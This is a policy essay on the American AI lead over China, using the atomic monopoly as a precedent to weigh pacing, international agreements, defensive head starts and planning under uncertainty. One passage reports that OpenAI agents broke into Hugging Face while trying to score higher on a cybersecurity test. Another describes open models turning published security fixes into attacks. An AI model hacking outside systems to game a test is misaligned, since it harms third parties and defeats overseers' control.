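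Forecasts have not improved nearly as much. Tsai and Schmidt could have tried any Chinese model on the market in the spring of 2024 without learning that DeepSeek-R1 was coming. Forecasters who rely on computing power could also repeat the mistake that analysts made when they trusted their uranium estimates over the calcium shipments from Bitterfeld. If they have undercounted smuggled or Chinese-made chips, they will overestimate how long the lead will last. They should check that count before attributing a surprisingly good Chinese model to distillation.

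Secret AI work is as hard to detect as secret nuclear work was in 1948. Public tests cover only the models that developers choose to release, and a Chinese laboratory working for the government could stop releasing its best models at any time. The measured lag would then grow each day, as it would if the laboratory had really fallen behind.

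## Planning for the end of an AI lead

If the American lead in AI is between three and eight months, the United States still has to decide how to use that time. The atomic monopoly is an obvious precedent, although AI differs from atomic energy in many ways and some lessons of the 1940s do not carry over. People in the industry already talk in nuclear terms. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, has compared the coming acceleration of AI research to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

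### Whether the nuclear comparison holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. Some study early attempts to control a new technology, while others study strategy between rival states, international institutions or safety rules for nuclear power. Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies are very different. It provides concepts such as deterrence and examples of failed plans to avoid. It also makes radical proposals easier to discuss, because the United States once offered to give up its nuclear monopoly.

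Hatz could hardly have found the comparison useless after selecting works that engage with nuclear history and make recommendations for AI. Making radical proposals respectable is a doubtful benefit, since it helps bad proposals as much as good ones. The warnings are more valuable, and two of the reviewed works apply them to leads. Ord describes how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, and concludes that developers should not leave safety work until just before they build very powerful AI, because their rivals would be too close behind. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's advantage.

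Zaidi and Dafoe, who wrote a history of the Baruch Plan, list eleven ways in which AI or its political setting differs from the atomic bomb in the 1940s. Several of these differences affect what a country can do with a lead. The American government owned its bombs, but private companies own the leading AI models, so a president cannot simply offer them to another country. A company that slows down also loses ground to its American competitors before it loses any to China.

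Extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can survive an attack and strike back, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI capability would stop being useful. If they are right, the disadvantage of falling behind in AI could keep growing, and a country that gave up its lead would lose more than the United States would have in 1946.

AI has also not caused a disaster comparable to Hiroshima. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer that it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its model training. But nobody died, and the breach is easier to dismiss than the destruction of a city.

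Zaidi and Dafoe add that the 1940s are in some sense a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the outcome. They recommend learning from how people made decisions along the way. The failure of the 1946 talks is therefore weak evidence that talks on AI will fail. The intelligence estimates are better evidence, because there were many of them and the official ones all predicted the first Soviet bomb later than it came.

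Horowitz and Kahn (2025) reject the comparison more firmly in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. Their first objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, used across the economy, while the most important political use of nuclear technology is in weapons. This rules out most schemes like the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, in which one authority would own everything dangerous, since banks and hospitals use the same models as hackers. It also strengthens the case for preparing at home, because a model that can find a flaw in a program can also help repair it, whereas an atomic bomb was no help in building a shelter.

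They also argue that AI has no input as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers get them into China, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make them. Natural uranium was also hard to control in the 1940s, because Soviet prospectors could find more of it. Chips may be a better barrier than natural uranium was, because a rival has to build the factories that make them. Either barrier delays a rival but doesn't prevent it from catching up. Horowitz and Kahn accept this and say the question is then how to use the delay.

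Their last objection is that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. They allow that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, might be an exception. They exaggerate how sudden the change was in 1949. The Soviet Union used its only bomb in Joe-1, its first nuclear test, and could not have dropped another on New York. But they are right that AI has no equivalent of that test.

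Specific dangers can still arrive at specific times, such as when a freely available model first becomes able to write working attacks on a certain kind of software. Planners therefore need a separate date for each capability. The adaptation window is the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability, and it may be longer or shorter than the average lag between models.

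### Widening the lead

In May 2026, Anthropic urged the American government to lengthen the country's AI lead. According to its *2028* (2026), the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped chip smuggling, cut off Chinese companies' access to restricted chips in foreign data centres, tightened controls on chipmaking equipment and prevented large-scale distillation. Anthropic describes the present task as "largely to avoid squandering our advantage".

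Anthropic's argument is partly about safety. It thinks that companies in a close race will release models without enough testing, and that governments will be reluctant to regulate them for fear of falling behind. It also expects an advantage in chips to grow. A company with more computing power can run more experiments, find better methods and use its better models to develop the next ones. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

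Anthropic would benefit commercially from most of these policies because they would hold back its competitors. That does not make the argument wrong, but its figure of 12 to 24 months deserves some scepticism. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and most measured lags at the time were no longer than that.

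Anthropic also expects a large American lead to make safety talks with China more productive, but the nuclear precedents suggest otherwise. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. Two cases cannot settle the question, but when the United States had its largest relative advantage, Stalin concentrated on removing it.

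A rival might be more willing to cooperate if it could share in the benefits. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips, defences and the economic gains from AI while denying chips to adversaries. The coalition would gradually admit less friendly countries that met its standards. For a rival, this is a better offer than permanent inferiority, but the founding members would write the standards. Soviet advisers objected in 1946 that any controlling body would really be American, and Chinese officials could make much the same objection to this coalition.

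### Spending the lead on safety

A longer lead improves safety only if someone uses the extra months. The usual proposal is to slow down, or "pace", the development of the most capable models. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability are developed in a given jurisdiction. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. They wanted the option of buying time, which competitive pressure made hard for any company or country to take alone.

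In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) endorsed slowing down that September. He thought AI was beginning to accelerate its own development, and he feared that a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying the dangers with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. With current models, he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

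In his next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work.

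Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research on making later models more capable. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he suspected this was slightly too low. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model to estimate how much the waiting periods would delay superintelligence. The other figures in the table are Lifland's. All the figures for waiting periods assume that companies continue to observe the waiting periods while AI progress accelerates.

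| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
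| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The delays are short because research continues during them. During a waiting period, researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. During the pretraining delay, they can keep looking for better methods and apply them when pretraining starts.

Amodei and Lifland can therefore both be right. Releasing a model six weeks late sets a company back significantly when American competitors are only a few months apart, even if it hardly changes when AI becomes dangerous. Lifland's estimate also leaves out what Anthropic does with the six weeks. If Anthropic uses them to make the weights much harder to steal, the delay may well be worthwhile.

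Outsiders cannot easily check how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong, where one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and was going to use its chips for later stages of training anyway. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) in September that earlier, temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and those evaluators could answer the reader's question.

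Other critics think the measures are far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He thinks that the car should stop and that Amodei is offering to slow down to 85.

The lead is also too short for the slowdown Amodei wants. He hopes for an extra year or two, but by his own figures the United States is rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. A lead of 12 to 24 months would be roughly long enough, which may be why Anthropic wants to widen the lead as well as use it to slow down. Chinese progress would probably also slow somewhat if American companies slowed down, because part of it depends on American models. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. No plausible American lead would last that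 long, so he concludes that such a slowdown would probably require an agreement with China.

### Trading the lead for an agreement

The American and Chinese governments are already talking, but about much less than governments discussed in 1946. At a summit in September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, even though Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

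After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

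Britain wants a broader agreement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes a "Manchester Compact" that Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would have four parts:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
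- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will seek an international agreement on regulating AI before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home.

These proposals would be easier to agree on because none would require the United States to give up any of its lead, so the dispute over who should go first hardly arises. That dispute would return if anyone proposed limits on training. The independent checks could also revive an old problem with inspection. Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would identify targets for American bombers, and an AI company could fear that an evaluator who understood its training methods would help a competitor copy them.

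Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

A pause of this kind is riskier than a halt in bomb production would have been in 1946. The United States would have kept its existing bombs during a halt, but an AI lead can shrink during negotiations. If China kept up its present pace, six months of talks would use up a six-month lead, and the Baruch Plan talks went on for about six months before they failed. Lifland's plan therefore needs a short deadline or some way of slowing Chinese companies during the talks.

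The United States might do better to trade its advantage in chips than its lead in models. The chip advantage is much larger and should last longer, and a government can release chips in stages and stop if the other side breaks its promises. But Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls, which takes the most valuable American offer out of the negotiation. He has a serious reason, since chips delivered to China cannot easily be taken back and would help its companies catch up. Still, it is unclear what China would receive for slowing down, apart from safety.

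Anthropic has also suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modeled on the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who did not believe this was a genuine call to slow down. The precedent also fits poorly with negotiating from a commanding lead, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy those missiles in 1987, when both had them and each could inspect the other.

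### Giving defenders a head start

The United States can also use its lead to prepare for when others have the same capabilities, which does not require China's consent. After the Hugging Face attack, Altman said companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to "harden" around new capabilities.

This has gone furthest in software. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks, only to selected partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. Firefox's developers used it to look for security flaws and, according to Anthropic, fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as their monthly average for 2025. With its Mythos 5.2 model in November, Anthropic again reserved a version with fewer safeguards for cybersecurity and biomedical organisations that apply for it.

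This is a good use of a lead because defenders get the dangerous capability first and can use it to reduce the danger. The partners are probably the organisations best able to use the capability. But a small hospital that runs old software benefits only if its suppliers fix their products and someone installs the updates.

Finding flaws faster can even help attackers. Firefox is open source, and its developers publish fixes, including those Mythos helps write, in the public code before users get them in a new release. An attacker can compare the old and new code, work out which flaw a fix closes, and attack people who still have the old version. Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 can do this for about $1,000 per release.

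The important delay has moved from finding flaws to delivering repairs. Firefox's developers could shorten it by releasing fixes sooner or by keeping them out of the public code until the release is ready. Many other products update much more slowly than a browser, and a better model alone does not get their owners to install fixes.

Mathematical proofs offer more lasting protection. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written computer-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, which are shared components that programmers use to build larger programs. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, including ones that nobody has found yet. But it covers only the stated property, sometimes only under narrow conditions. One of the proofs, for example, rules out memory errors in certain single-threaded test programs for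 inputs up to a set size. A program that uses a proven library can still have flaws elsewhere.

Governments can help with the slow parts. The British government has put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. It is also passing a law requiring providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Burnham linked this work to a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, whose speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI.

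### A planning example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose that leading companies have a dangerous capability today, and that the lead, in this case the adaptation window, will last 3 months with a probability of 20 percent, 6 months with 50 percent or 9 months with 30 percent. A defence against the capability takes 5 months to build. Its chance of being ready in time is

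P(ready) = P(L ≥ d + T),

where L is the length of the lead, d is the delay before work starts and T is the time the work takes.

| Work starts | Defence ready | If the lead is 3 months (20%) | If 6 months (50%) | If 9 months (30%) | Chance of being in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Month 5 | Too late | In time | In time | 80% |
| Two months late | Month 7 | Too late | Too late | In time | 30% |

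In this example, a two-month delay cuts the chance of success by 50 percentage points, though a planner who looked only at the average lead of 6.3 months would think there was more than a month to spare. The drop is so steep because the example allows only three possible lead lengths. With a smoother range, each week of delay would reduce the chance of success slightly.

A planner should therefore use the early end of the range as the deadline. In the example, even an immediate start fails if the lead lasts only 3 months, so the planner also needs a temporary measure that is ready sooner, such as disconnecting the most exposed systems. Even a forecaster's earliest date may be too late. All the dated official estimates of the Soviet bomb put the earliest possible test later than the actual one. If the leads in the example were a third shorter, at 2, 4 and 6 months, an immediate start would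 succeed only 30 percent of the time and a late start would never succeed.

Whether to start the slowest measures first depends on who does the work. Suppose that the same team must also build a second defence, which takes 2 months. If the team starts with the slow defence, that one has an 80 percent chance of being ready in time and the quick one has a 30 percent chance. If the team starts with the quick defence, it is certain to be ready in time, but the slow one has only a 30 percent chance. Starting with the slow defence is therefore better only if it is worth more than 1.4 times as much as the quick one. It is usually best to have a second team, so that the slow work can start at once without delaying the rest. In American civil defence in the 1940s, nobody had the authority to start the slow work.

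Planners can protect themselves against bad forecasts by tying action to observed events, but they need to choose the right event. If work starts only when a rival has the capability, the defence in the example arrives five months after the danger. The capability's first appearance in a leading model is a better signal, because it opens the adaptation window. Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, and by October an open-weight model could turn Firefox fixes into attacks. A company that started a five-month defence in April would have finished just in time to meet these attacks. The window for Mythos Preview's full abilities may be longer, because finding a flaw unaided is harder than working from a published fix.

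An event also has little effect if nobody has decided beforehand how to respond to it. Truman knew about the Soviet bomb for nine months before the Korean War without agreeing to large-scale rearmament. But the first response should take little money or effort, because many signals will be false. The Air Force's detection network had 111 false alarms before it detected the Soviet nuclear test. Testing the new AI model is a sensible first step, and the plan should say in advance who pays for the defence if the test confirms the danger.

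Detection needs its own budget, separate from forecasting. In the example, detection does not change the 80 percent chance that the main defence is ready in time. It helps in the other 20 percent of cases, when the lead ends in month 3 and the defence arrives in month 5. Defenders can then use the temporary measure for those two months, which they would not know to do if they relied on the forecast. An agency that sets its detection budget by the forecast will cut it when the danger looks distant, which nearly happened to the American network in September 1949. For AI, detection includes testing open-weight models on release, but it also has to cover stolen weights, unreleased models and unexplained attacks.

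### The cost of acting too early

Planners who act early waste effort when they prepare for the wrong danger. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes this problem in Anthropic's own safety rules. He writes that when a company commits to a rigid list of requirements for future models, 95 percent of its compliance work may go to requirements that turn out to matter very little, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. Legislatures find such mistakes much harder to correct than a company does, since a company can revise its own rules fairly easily.

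Waiting has the opposite problem. The effects of a technology are often hard to predict until it is too late to manage them easily, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Anthropic responded in 2025 by supporting laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, so that later rules could rest on better evidence. By 2026, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough to require testing and to let the government block dangerous models, as aviation regulators can block unsafe aircraft. An AI company has an interest in saying that earlier regulation would have been premature, but his example of misdirected requirements is plausible, and it comes from rules that Anthropic wrote for itself.

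The planning example can show when it is worth waiting for more information. Suppose the planner is not sure which defence to build and has a chance q of choosing the right one today. After two months of study, the choice will certainly be right. Starting at once then succeeds with probability 0.8q, and waiting succeeds with probability 0.3. Starting at once is better if

0.8q > 0.3, or q > 0.375.

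The planner should therefore start at once if the first choice has more than a 37.5 percent chance of being right, even if it is probably wrong. This assumes that a wrong choice does no harm beyond the lost opportunity. If it would also waste a lot of money or impose a rule that is hard to repeal, the planner needs to be more confident.

Measures that help against many different attacks, such as faster software updates, tested backups and incident reporting, have a high q and are the safest to start early. A detailed law about a capability that no model yet has would have a lower q, as would a long pause that begins before researchers know what they would study. Some early measures can increase the danger. Hatz cites work by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. A company that spends its lead on safety research therefore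 also needs to decide in advance which results would justify a release.
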